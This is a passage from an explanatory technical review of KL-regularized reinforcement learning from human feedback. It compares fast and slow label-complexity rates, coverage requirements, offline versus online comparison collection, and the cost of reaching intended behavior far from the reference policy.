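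Part of the saving at large β arises because the penalized goal requires little learning. If the true gap is at most 1, the reference policy starts within 1/(8β) of the best penalized value. With β = 1, the 13 observations therefore reduce a shortfall of at most 0.125 to 0.01. With β = 12.5 or more, the reference policy is already within 0.01, so the learner needs no observations. Even the best penalized policy gives the better response only 73% of the time when β = 1 and the gap is 1.

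### The general theorem and its lower bound

Zhao and colleagues proved a fast rate for any number of prompts and responses, assuming that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. When people give numerical ratings, a number of labels of order

log N/(βε)

is enough, after an initial batch whose size depends on coverage and hardly at all on ε. N is the covering number, which measures how many different reward functions the learner has to choose among. More precisely, it is the size of the smallest list of functions such that every function in the class lies close to one on the list. For a linear reward model with d weights, log N is roughly d · log(1/ε). It therefore plays the part that d, the number of effective parameters, played in the illustrative formula n ≈ 2dK/ε².

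They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. For ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, there are problems that require a number of labels of order

min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²}

The first term is smaller when ε is less than β, and the second is smaller when ε is greater than β. So when β is less than ε, no method can learn faster than the slow rate.

The proof constructs a hard problem from M prompts with two responses each. In each pair, one response has an average rating of 1/2 + c and the other 1/2, and learning about one prompt doesn't help with another. Telling which response is better takes on the order of 1/c² ratings per prompt, or M/c² in total. With far fewer ratings, the learner will fail to favor the better response on a substantial share of prompts.

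The learner loses at least about c²/(8β) on each prompt where it fails if c is small compared with β, and an amount proportional to c if c is large. The problem is hardest when c makes the total loss just above ε. In the first case, c² is then proportional to βε, and the learner needs about M/(βε) ratings. In the second case, c is proportional to ε, and the learner needs about M/ε² ratings. There are 2^M possible reward functions, so log N is proportional to M. The same switch from quadratic to linear loss that appears with two responses therefore determines the rate for the whole problem.

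Ignoring constants, the penalty reduces the feedback needed by a factor of β/ε. Ziegler and colleagues used penalties of 0.1 and 0.03 for summarization. With those penalties, a developer who wants to come within 0.01 of the best penalized value, a hundredth of a standard deviation of reward, would reduce the feedback needed by factors of about 10 and 3. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, neither penalty changes the rate. The theorem therefore helps most when developers want high precision or use a much stronger penalty than these. In simulations with five responses and a ten-dimensional reward function, Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty greatly affected the number of samples needed.

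The fast rate slightly predates its application to human feedback. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit Tiapkin and colleagues (2023) with the first such result, for a learner exploring an unknown environment. They also note that analyses of penalized algorithms still give a 1/ε² rate when they measure performance by reward alone.

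Ji and colleagues studied a simple problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among A responses and sees a noisy rating of each one it chooses. The learner's total shortfall over T rounds is called regret. When the penalty strength β is above √(A/T), their method's regret grows like A · log²T/β, leaving out smaller factors. Below that threshold, it grows like √(AT), as it does without a penalty. They proved nearly matching lower bounds in both cases.

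With A = 10 responses and T = 100,000 rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01. A learner without a penalty would have an average shortfall of about √(A/T) per round, which is also 0.01. So the penalty changes the rate only if β is larger than the average shortfall the learner would have without it.

When the learner has to use a dataset collected in advance, the switch comes at the same point. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for S prompts, A responses and a coverage coefficient C. The shortfall is about √(SAC/n) when n is below SAC/β² and about SAC/(βn) above that, and both formulas equal β at the switch.

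### Ratings and comparisons

A rating, such as a score from 1 to 5, directly measures the reward of one response, whereas a comparison does not. Zhao and colleagues proved a fast rate for both kinds of label. If true rewards lie between 0 and B, their upper bound is of order e^B · log N/(βε) for comparisons and B² · log N/(βε) for ratings. When B is 1, the factors e^B and B² are about 2.7 and 1, but when B is 10, they are about 22,000 and 100.

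The lower bound for comparisons has the same form as the one for ratings and contains no e^B, because the hard problems used to prove it have reward gaps below 1/4. For small ε, the upper and lower bounds therefore match only if the range of rewards is fixed. In the hard problem with M prompts, the proof shows that any method needs at least M/(512βε) comparisons, and an actual method may need many more. With 1,000 prompts, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the minimum is about 19,500.

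The exponential factor appears because people's choices carry little information when they are nearly unanimous. When two responses are equally good, n comparisons estimate the gap with a standard error of 2/√n. When the gap is 10, people choose the worse response only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the standard error rises to about 148/√n. It is then easy to learn which response is better but hard to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 9.

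In the two-response example, the standard error of 2/√n quadruples the amount of data needed. A learner with β = 1 needs about 50 comparisons instead of 13 observations, and a learner without a penalty needs 40,000 instead of 10,000. The penalized learner still needs only about 50 if the gap is large. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the best penalized policy gives each response exactly as often as people prefer it, so the learner only has to estimate that frequency. The resulting shortfall averages about 1/(2n), regardless of the gap's size.

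A reference policy that rarely gives the better response can make the problem much harder. Suppose the gap is 10 and the reference policy gives the better response once in 22,000 times. With β = 1, the strong preference and the low starting probability cancel, so the best penalized policy gives each response half the time. A small error in the estimated gap then changes the policy noticeably. To come within 0.01 of the best penalized value, the learner needs about 275,000 comparisons between these two responses, about 5,500 times as many as with a uniform reference policy. The exponential factor in the upper bound is therefore needed for some problems, though it is far too large for others.

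Other results cover learners that gather comparisons while they train. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyzes a learner that samples responses from the policy implied by its current estimate, with no extra incentive to try uncertain ones. As Ji and colleagues summarize the bound, the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. However, the bound also contains the factor e^(2/β)/β and the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering responses whose reward it cannot determine from earlier data.

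In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) removed the eluder dimension from the bounds for both ratings and comparisons. Their bound for ratings still contains the factor e^(2/β)/β, which grows more than 600 million times larger when β falls from 1 to 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only if the penalty is strong. Wang and colleagues find that methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses have better bounds when the penalty is weaker.

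Both papers also cover preferences that no reward function can describe, such as when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The learner looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least as often as any rival's, with a KL penalty on both policies. Wang and colleagues show that the total shortfall still grows only like a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the fast rate does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula being right.

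### Problems with many steps

The results so far treat a response as a single choice. A long conversation, or a task that involves using software tools, requires many choices, and each can affect what happens later. Liu studied a general version of this problem. At every step the learner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, minus β times the KL divergence between its action probabilities and those of the reference policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best penalized value is

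KH³/(ε · max{ε, β})

plus a smaller term, KH. Here K is the number of state–action pairs, not a KL budget, and H is the horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. If ε is below β, the formula becomes KH³/(βε), the fast rate. If ε is above β, it becomes KH³/ε², the same as for a learner without a penalty. With 1,000 state–action pairs, a horizon of 10 and ε = 0.1, it gives 100 million samples without a penalty and 10 million with β = 1, leaving out constants.

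Earlier fast-rate bounds for this setting grew with H⁵. Under those bounds, a penalty improved the guarantee only if β was more than H² times ε, or 100 times ε for a horizon H of 10. In Liu's result, a penalty improves the guarantee as soon as β exceeds ε.

The proof extends the identity between shortfall and KL divergence to entire sequences of actions. The shortfall is β times the KL divergence between the learned policy's distribution over sequences and that of the best penalized policy. Adding up the worst possible error at each of the H steps would give a bound with a factor of H⁴. Liu reduced this to H³ by using the fact that errors at successive steps come from the same misestimated parts of the environment, which makes their total smaller than the sum of the worst cases.

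Liu also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if it chooses each sample based on earlier ones. This lower bound applies when ε is roughly below the smaller of H and H²/β. Some such limit is necessary because the reference policy falls short by at most H³/(8β), so with a strong enough penalty, the learner can keep that policy and collect no data.

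Simulations on a small problem show both rates. The learner chooses once between two options, each leading to a state that gives a reward at every step until the process leaves it. Liu set the horizon H to 40, tried four values of β and simulated 900 datasets for each point on the curves. With n samples per state–action pair, the worst-case shortfall fell like 1/√n until n reached about H³/β², which is 64,000 for β = 1, and like 1/n after that. For n between 100 and 30 million, the measured shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the theoretical formula.

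In a second set of runs, with horizons H from 20 to 320, the shortfall in the fast regime grew like H^3.02. The exponent fell to 2.06 when Liu changed the problem so that the learner could never visit the same state twice. An error about a state counts again each time the learner returns to it. These simulations are important evidence because the constants in the proof are very loose. Most of the simulated sample sizes were too small for the upper bound to apply.

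Each of Liu's samples is an observed transition, not a human label. The learner takes an action in some state and sees which state comes next. It knows the reward of every action from the start and has to learn where actions lead. When a language model is fine-tuned on comparisons, the rewards are unknown and people have to supply information about them, but there are no transitions to learn, because adding a token to a response always leads to the longer text. When every transition is certain, the leading term in Liu's error formula is zero. The result shows that a fast rate with a switch at ε ≈ β can hold in long tasks, but KH³/(βε) does not estimate how many comparisons such a task would need.

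## Does it matter whether comparisons are collected once or during training?

The fast rate of order 1/(βε) depends on which responses people label. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, the learner needs a first batch of labels on the reference policy's responses, then collects the rest on responses from a partly trained policy. Developers who collect all their labels at the start can still reach the fast rate, but they may need many times more labels if the reference policy rarely gives the responses that the best penalized policy favors.

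### Coverage and the first batch

The size of the first batch depends on a coverage coefficient, D². Two reward functions that the learner considers possible may differ more in their scores on one response than they do on average over the reference policy's responses. D² is the largest possible ratio of their squared difference on one response to their average squared difference over the reference policy's responses. If D² is 10, a reward model whose squared error averages 0.01 on the reference policy's responses has a squared error of at most 0.1 on any response.

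When every response has its own independent reward, D² is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. For the prompt about the sky, where the reference policy gives the clear answer 10% of the time, D² is 10. With 1,000 equally likely prompts of this kind, where feedback on one doesn't help predict rewards for the others, D² is 10,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, D² can be as low as about d if the reference policy's responses vary enough in every feature. The version of D² for comparisons ignores any amount added equally to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

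The first batch has to make the reward model accurate to within about β on every response. With m labels, the average squared error on the reference policy's responses is about log N/m, where N is the covering number, so the squared error on any single response is at most about D² · log N/m. Setting this equal to β² gives

m ≈ D² · log N/β²

This first batch is the burn-in. Once the errors are below β, the policy fitted to the reward model is already fairly similar to the best penalized policy. In the proof, the policies that matter for the shortfall give each response at most e⁴ (about 55) times the probability that the fitted policy gives it. The learner then samples a second batch of responses from the fitted policy, collects about log N/(βε) labels on them, and refits the reward model to both batches. The second batch concentrates on responses that the final policy is likely to give,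 so its size does not depend on D². Coverage therefore adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. The scheme also needs labelers only twice, which helps because collecting labels while a model is training is expensive.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives the better one only 1% of the time. If β is 0.2 and the better response is worth 0.92 more, the best penalized policy gives each response half the time. People rate one response at a time, with noise of standard deviation 1. If they rate only the reference policy's responses, 1 rating in 100 is of the better response, and reducing the average shortfall to 0.001 takes about 63,000 ratings.

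With two batches, about 2,500 ratings are enough to estimate the gap to within roughly β. The fitted policy then usually gives the better response between 27% and 73% of the time. Another 2,500 to 3,200 ratings of its responses reduce the shortfall to 0.001, for a total of less than a tenth of 63,000. Comparisons have the same problem, because only about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference policy contain both responses, compared with half of pairs sampled from the best penalized policy.

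The burn-in also delays the benefit of the fast rate, because it is larger than the second batch whenever ε is above β/D². With β = 0.1 and D² = 100, the burn-in takes 10,000 · log N labels, while the second batch for ε = 0.01 takes 1,000 · log N. The total doesn't start to grow like 1/ε until ε falls below about 0.001, although in theory the fast rate begins at ε ≈ β, which is 0.1 here.

### One fixed dataset

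With a fixed dataset, a reward model can also badly overrate responses that people seldom compared. Suppose a dataset has thousands of comparisons between common responses and one comparison in which an unusual response happened to win. The reward model that best fits these choices gives the unusual response a very high score, so a policy that always gives the top-scoring response will give that one.

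More data does not necessarily solve this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, without penalizing how far the model moves. It shows that a policy that trusts the best-fitting reward model can have an average shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. In the same setting, a more cautious method has a shortfall that shrinks like √(d/n) with n comparisons, which is the slow rate.

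Theorists call the cautious method pessimism. It scores each response by its fitted reward minus a margin that is larger where there is less data. The unusual response with one lucky win has a very large margin, so it no longer ranks first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularization that developers already use when training the policy can serve the same purpose.

Pessimism also makes the fast rate possible with a fixed dataset. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, combined it with the KL penalty and found that the number of labels needed is of order

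G · log N/(βε)

where G is the coverage coefficient averaged over the best penalized policy's responses. The data therefore have to represent only the responses that the best policy gives. If each response has its own independent reward, a terrible response that the reference policy gives once in a million times raises D² to at least a million, but adds less than 1 to G.

The proof shows that the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the reward estimate under some policy between the learned one and the best one. A fixed dataset may represent this intermediate policy poorly. But if the estimate never exceeds the true reward, the average squared error is at least as large under the best policy as under the intermediate one, so controlling the error there is enough.

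The number of labels needed is still proportional to the coverage factor C, the largest factor by which the best penalized policy raises the probability of any response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in general. When the dataset comes from the reference policy, some problems require C · log N · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} labels, ignoring constants. In the two-response example, C is 50, and a fixed dataset had to be about 25 times as large as one sampled from the best policy.

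Using half the χ² divergence as the penalty, instead of KL divergence, removes the coverage factor, so about log N/(βε) labels from a fixed dataset are enough, without pessimism. The χ² divergence averages the square of (π/π0 − 1) over the reference policy's responses, so it penalizes large increases in a rare response's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. In simulations with linear rewards, coverage clearly affected the shortfall under the KL penalty but made very little difference under the χ² penalty once the dataset was large enough.

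However, changing the penalty also changes which policy is best. In the two-response example, about 2,500 ratings of the reference policy's responses would be enough instead of 63,000, but the best policy under the new penalty gives the better response only 5.5% of the time instead of 50%. The learner needs less data largely because the best policy is now closer to the reference policy.

### New responses without new labels

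Training can also sample new responses without asking people to label them. The standard three-step procedure does this, while DPO usually trains only on the responses in the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared the coverage the two approaches need when both start from the same fixed comparisons. They call the first approach online, although it involves no new human feedback.

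Suppose the comparisons for the sky prompt include only the vague answer and the rambling one. A policy can fit them well while giving those two answers 1% of the time and nonsense 99% of the time, because DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has changed from the reference policy. If the reference policy never produces the nonsense, the fine-tuned policy's KL divergence from it is infinite, even though DPO's formula comes from the KL-penalized goal.

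Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best penalized policy only under global coverage, meaning that no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does. The reference policy must therefore give every possible response some minimum probability, which is hard to satisfy for long text. A method that samples from the current policy can measure the KL divergence from the reference policy and penalize it directly, so it needs this bound only for policies whose KL divergence is below some limit.

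Even this weaker condition can be demanding, because KL divergence limits the average log-ratio, not the largest ratio. Within a budget of 2 nats, a policy can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy gives it hundreds of millions of times less often. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that such extreme ratios do not occur. Under the same assumption, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* reduced the number of labels from order R²/ε² to R/(βε), where R is the largest ratio within the budget. It left open whether a second batch of labels could make the dependence on R additive here too.

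Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, which applies DPO's loss to the fixed comparisons and estimates the KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples. On Reddit summaries, it had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better on general chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of sampling during training therefore requires no additional human judgments.

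### Feedback throughout training

If people label responses throughout training, the learner can reach the fast rate without any assumption about what the reference policy covers. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved this for ratings in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, where the rate applies to regret, the total shortfall over T rounds.

With a penalty, the shortfall in each round is roughly the squared error of the reward estimate divided by β. The squared error after t ratings is about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds. Without a penalty, the shortfall in each round is closer to 1/√t, which adds up to about 2√T. Over 100,000 rounds, these sums are about 12 and 632, though the first still has to be divided by β and both leave out other factors.

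The method relies on optimism, the reverse of pessimism. It scores each response by the fitted reward plus a margin for uncertainty. If this score is never below the true reward, only the error under the current policy matters, and people are rating that policy's responses. The resulting number of ratings is about log N/(βε) times the eluder dimension, which replaces the coverage coefficient. Zhao, Ye and colleagues say that their results extend readily to comparisons.

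For a fixed list of A responses, their bound grows with A². Ji and colleagues reduced this to A, a tenfold improvement with 10 responses. In simulations with four responses and a million rounds, the worst-case total shortfall of a learner without a penalty grew like √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a penalty of strength β between 0.002 and 0.2, the shortfall's growth slowed over time, and it slowed more under stronger penalties. The weakest penalty, 0.002, equals the theoretical switching point, √(A/T).

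Optimism is hard to use with a language model because it requires computing a margin of uncertainty for a huge number of possible responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* showed that the learner does not need optimism. In each round, a person compares a response from the policy that looks best on current estimates with one from the reference policy.

Without a penalty, such a greedy learner may drop the best response if it does badly in its first few comparisons, and never find out that those results were bad luck. A KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the best policy under the penalty gives each response at least exp(−B/β) times its reference probability, whatever the reward estimates are. The learner therefore keeps trying every response that the reference policy gives, without needing a margin for uncertainty.

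### Guarantees at realistic penalties

The floor, exp(−B/β), falls very quickly as the penalty weakens. The table shows this floor for rewards between 0 and 1, and the number of comparisons that the greedy sampling paper's theorem for fixed datasets requires for ε = 0.1 when the dataset comes from the reference policy. The comparison counts leave out a factor of log(N/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

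| Penalty strength β | Lowest possible share of a response's reference probability | Comparisons in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 18,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 790 billion |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ % | 2 × 10⁴⁷ |

The last column contains the factor exp(2B/β). One candidate policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of nearly exp(B/β) while another lowers it by as much, so the ratio between them can approach exp(2B/β). The simulations in the greedy sampling paper all used β = 1, where the floor is high, and greedy sampling still did slightly worse than optimism. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025), the best β for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, was around 0.01 to 0.02. With β that small, the greedy guarantee is too weak to be useful if rewards range from 0 to 1.

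Some of these exponential factors reflect real difficulties. The lower bound for fixed datasets allows C to be as large as exp(1/(4β)), which is about 12 for β = 0.1 and 270,000 for β = 0.02. When C is that large, the best penalized policy must strongly favor a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

Li and Yan found that a published optimistic method for comparisons can also fail for an exponentially long time. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equally often. The method makes optimistic estimates of how responses compare with a baseline that mostly gives the good response, and it asks people to compare two samples from the current policy. If the first comparison involves only bad responses, it gives no information about how they compare with the good one, so the optimistic estimates rank them higher. The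 policy then almost never gives the good response, and further comparisons between the two bad ones cannot correct the mistake.

With at least 16% probability, the shortfall stays at 0.5 or more for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the learner considers possible. For r_max = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds with β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ with β = 0.02. The floor still guarantees that the good response will eventually appear, but far too late to be useful.

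Pairing the current policy's response with one from the reference policy has a different weakness. If the reference policy's responses are nearly always terrible, the current policy's response wins almost every time, and people's choices hardly help distinguish good responses from slightly better ones. Li and Yan proved that an optimistic method with this pairing can also stall. Greedy sampling uses the same pairing, but their proof does not cover it.

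For comparisons, the range of rewards contributes a separate factor, e^B. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, an algorithm that avoids this exponential dependence when people give feedback during training. Earlier researchers had conjectured that this was impossible.

Li and Yan went further and also removed the exponential dependence on 1/β. Their method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. The comparisons stay informative as both policies improve. Apart from a term for how poorly the reference policy matches human preferences, the constants in their bound grow only polynomially with the number of responses and the range of rewards.

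The tradeoff is a slower rate. Total shortfall grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which corresponds to about 1/ε^(2+β) comparisons. With β = 0.02, this is close to the slow rate of 1/ε², and with β = 1 it is 1/ε³. Li and Yan conjecture that any method avoiding exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind. Their analysis covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, so it does not yet apply to a language model that generalizes across prompts.

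The two-batch scheme avoids exp(1/β) and keeps the fast rate for comparisons, but only by assuming good coverage. Its burn-in grows like 1/β², so with D² = 100 and β = 0.02 it is 250,000 · log N comparisons. For a reward model with 100 weights and ε = 0.01, log N is roughly 460, so the burn-in is about 115 million comparisons before constants. The summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues has 64,832 comparisons. A real model may well need far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires, but at penalties this weak the theorem gives developers no practical assurance of a saving.

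## Does the saving survive when the goal is the intended behavior?

The fast rate applies to the penalized goal, whose best policy is a compromise between the behavior people want and the reference policy π0. To get the intended behavior itself, developers have to weaken the penalty as they aim for more accuracy, and the number of labels needed then grows like 1/ε² again. Part of the saving remains, because behavior close to π0 takes fewer labels to reach than behavior far from it.

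### The penalty has to shrink with the error

Suppose people want the model to follow some intended policy, and let C be that policy's KL divergence from π0. On the penalized goal, the intended policy scores its expected true reward minus βC. The best penalized policy scores at least that much. A learned policy that falls short of the best by an amount L therefore scores at least the intended policy's reward minus βC minus L. Its own KL penalty can only lower its score, so its expected reward is at least as high as its score. This gives

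intended policy's reward − learned policy's reward ≤ βC + L

The term βC is the shortfall caused by the compromise, and it does not depend on the number of labels. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* shows that the learning error L is at most of order log N/(βn) after n labels, where N is the covering number. The rest is a short derivation from that bound, not a published theorem. It leaves out constants and, for now, the first batch of labels that the bound requires.

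A strong penalty makes the first term large, and a weak one makes the second large. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at β = √(log N/(Cn)), where it comes to 2√(C · log N/n). Setting this equal to ε gives

n = 4C · log N/ε², with β = ε/(2C)

This is the slow rate. One factor of 1/ε comes from the fast rate, and the other comes from β, which has to shrink in proportion to ε. The distribution-shift argument gave nearly the same formula, n ≈ 2dK/ε², with the KL budget K in place of C and the number of parameters d in place of log N.

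A better algorithm would not restore the fast rate in general. If two responses differ in true reward by 2ε and the learner doesn't know which is better, guessing loses ε of reward on average, and identifying the better one takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

The first batch, or burn-in, grows more. Its size is D² · log N/β², where D² is the coverage coefficient. With β = ε/(2C), this becomes 4C²D² · log N/ε², so the burn-in, which previously did not depend on ε, now also grows like 1/ε². The table shows the sizes of both batches for ε = 0.1, log N = 100 and D² = 100.

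| Distance C of the intended policy (nats) | Penalty β | Second batch | First batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| 5 | 0.01 | 200,000 | 100 million |
| 13.8 | 0.0036 | 550,000 | 760 million |

These label counts are sufficient, but a real learner may need far fewer. When the labels are comparisons, the sizes of both batches also include a factor of e^B, where B is the range of rewards.

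The size of the second batch is proportional to C, so an intended policy 0.1 nats away needs a fiftieth as many labels in that batch as one 5 nats away. A learner without a penalty needs on the order of log N/ε² labels on the hardest problems, which is 10,000 here. The penalized learner's second batch is smaller than that only if C is below about a quarter of a nat. The penalty therefore saves labels when the intended behavior is close to what the model already does, but such behavior can't be much better than the model's current behavior. A policy 0.1 nats away can raise the average reward by at most 0.45 standard deviations, according to the σ√(2K) cap on improvement.

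The objection is weaker if the KL term represents something people want that the reward leaves out. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers did not judge coherence, and much of it came from the penalty. If β matched how much people value staying close to π0, the penalized goal would be the intended goal, and the fast rate would apply to it directly. But developers usually choose β by trying several values and keeping the one that works best, so there is little reason to think it matches what people value.

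Liu reaches the same conclusion for problems with many steps. If the reference policy chooses evenly among A actions at each step, the best penalized value is within βH · log A of the best value without a penalty, where H is the horizon. H · log A corresponds to C, because always taking one particular action adds log A nats of KL divergence per step. Coming within ε of the best unpenalized value this way requires β ≈ ε/(H · log A). With four actions, a horizon of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.007. Since β is then far below ε, the number of samples is again of order KH³/ε², as it is without a penalty, where K is the number of state–action pairs.

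At the other extreme, a very strong penalty makes data unnecessary because the best penalized policy is almost the same as π0, but that policy also earns almost no more reward than π0. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, its expected reward exceeds π0's by at most 1/(4β). This bound is 0.02 at β = 12.5, the penalty strength at which the learner in the earlier two-response example needed no observations.

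### The cost of rare behavior

C depends on how often the reference policy, π0, already does what people want. The smallest change that makes a model always behave acceptably is to keep π0's acceptable responses in their original proportions and drop the rest. If π0 gives acceptable responses with total probability p, this change moves the model log(1/p) nats from π0. That is 0.7 nats if half of π0's responses are acceptable, 6.9 if one in a thousand is, and 13.8 if one in a million is.

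How far fine-tuning must move a model depends on the total probability the model already gives to all the responses people would accept. Making it always give one particular 100-token response, whose tokens each had a 50% chance, means moving it 69 nats, but few tasks require one exact wording. Partial success requires less movement. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 10% of responses takes only 1.1 nats, and raising it to half takes 6.2.

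A penalty holds rare behavior back even if the learner knows the true reward exactly. Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than all the others. The best penalized policy multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), with these results:

| Penalty strength β | Share of the better response |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

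The response reaches a probability of one half at β ≈ 0.072 (1/β = 13.8). The change is abrupt, so a developer who tries only β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 could conclude that the model cannot produce the behavior. At β = 0.1 the policy loses 0.98 of the possible reward, not far below the bound βC = 1.38.

C is an average over prompts, so it can hide a failure on a small share of them. If only 1% of prompts call for the one-in-a-million response, and π0 already does the right thing on the others, C is just 0.14 nats. But never giving that response lowers average reward by only 0.01, so a policy can come within ε = 0.01 of the intended one without learning the new behavior. A developer who cares about those prompts has to set a much smaller ε or measure performance on them separately.

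Rare responses are also hard to get labels for. The summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues contains 64,832 comparisons. If people compared that many pairs sampled from π0 for this one prompt, there would be only about a 12% chance that at least one pair included the better response. If none did, the reward model's score for that response would have to be generalized from comparisons between other responses.

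If π0 never gives a response, the best penalized policy can't give it either, because reweighting leaves a probability of zero at zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real language models usually give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small. If rewards lie between −B and B, the penalized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(2B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 485 million, so a response that starts with a probability of one in a trillion ends below 0.05%.

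In practice, training has a tighter limit because reinforcement learning can only reward responses it samples. A response with a probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly not be among the 2 million that Ziegler and colleagues sampled, and removing the penalty would not make it appear.

### When one response is clearly best

Far fewer comparisons may be enough if the learner only has to find the best response. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Enoch Hyunwook Kang argues that fast-rate theorems use a stricter criterion than many applications need. Minimizing the penalized shortfall requires matching the best policy's probabilities for every response, while using the reward model to pick one response only requires that the right one rank first.

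With two responses and a clear gap between them, the chance of ranking them wrongly falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. If the gap is 1, people prefer the better response 73% of the time, and a majority vote over 44 comparisons brings the expected loss below 0.01. Doubling that to about 87 brings it below 0.0001. The number of comparisons needed to reach an expected loss of ε grows like log(1/ε), much more slowly than at the fast rate.

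With a gap of 0.1, the same calculation gives about 1,850 and 5,500 comparisons. The growth is still logarithmic, but the starting number is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. If the gap could be as small as ε, the number of comparisons needed again scales as 1/ε².

Kang extends the logarithmic rate to a reward model that covers many prompts and responses, trained on comparisons between the reference policy's responses. The result needs several assumptions:

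- The true reward belongs to the class of functions that the learner considers, and the learner finds the function in that class that fits the comparisons best.
- The class is compact, which roughly means that a finite list of functions can approximate all of it to any chosen accuracy.
- On practically every prompt, the best response beats every other response that π0 can give by at least a fixed margin. This must hold for every reward function in the class, not only the true one.

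Under these assumptions, a reward function that picks wrong responses often enough to matter also fits comparisons worse, with an average loss higher by at least a fixed amount γ. Such a function can fit the data best only if the sample is unrepresentative, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The efficiency comes from the margin, and the theorem for fixed datasets does not involve the penalty strength β. In the theorem for feedback collected during training, a KL penalty ensures that the policy keeps sampling all of π0's responses. A weaker penalty makes that theorem's guarantee worse, because the number of pairwise comparisons needed contains a factor of exp(8B/β), which is about 3,000 for B = β = 1.

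The constants in the guarantee are large even for a fixed dataset. With γ = 0.01 and B = 1, each tenfold reduction in ε requires about 21 million more comparisons. The results of Kang's simulations were much better than the guarantee. The simulations used six responses, a reward function with 25 weights and a reference policy that gave each response equally often. When the learner collected comparisons during training, the loss from picking the top-ranked response was close to zero well before the 100th comparison. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, exponential decay fit the average loss better than 1/n decay.

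The simulated problem was favorable. The code tried candidate problems until it found one where the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt, which took 47 attempts. The lead in that problem averaged 1.9. The learner's class of reward functions also included one that scores all responses equally, so the class did not meet the margin assumption. Kang acknowledges this and presents the simulations as an illustration.

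The margin assumption is more doubtful for open-ended writing, where changing one word of the best response usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang suggests reading the assumption as a separation between responses that people can tell apart. Such a separation is plausible for a short list of clearly different candidates, or for questions with one right answer, but it is hard to see how it could hold for every text a language model might produce.

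The policy also may not produce the best response even when the reward model ranks it first. In the example with three answers about the sky, a policy trained with β = 0.5 and a perfect reward model gives the clear answer only 66% of the time. A policy that always gives the top-ranked response has to move the full C nats from π0. A developer who samples from π0 needs about a million samples to find a one-in-a-million response.

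A margin does reduce the reward lost to the compromise, though. In the sky example, the best penalized policy with β = 0.2 falls 0.02 short of the highest possible reward, much less than the bound βC = 0.46. With β = 0.1 it falls 0.0001 short. If the margin stays fixed, β only has to shrink like 1/log(1/ε), so a penalized learner can reach the intended behavior at the fast rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The objection to the fast-rate theorems is therefore weaker for goals with a clear best response than the general formula implies.

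### Training that moves far from the reference policy

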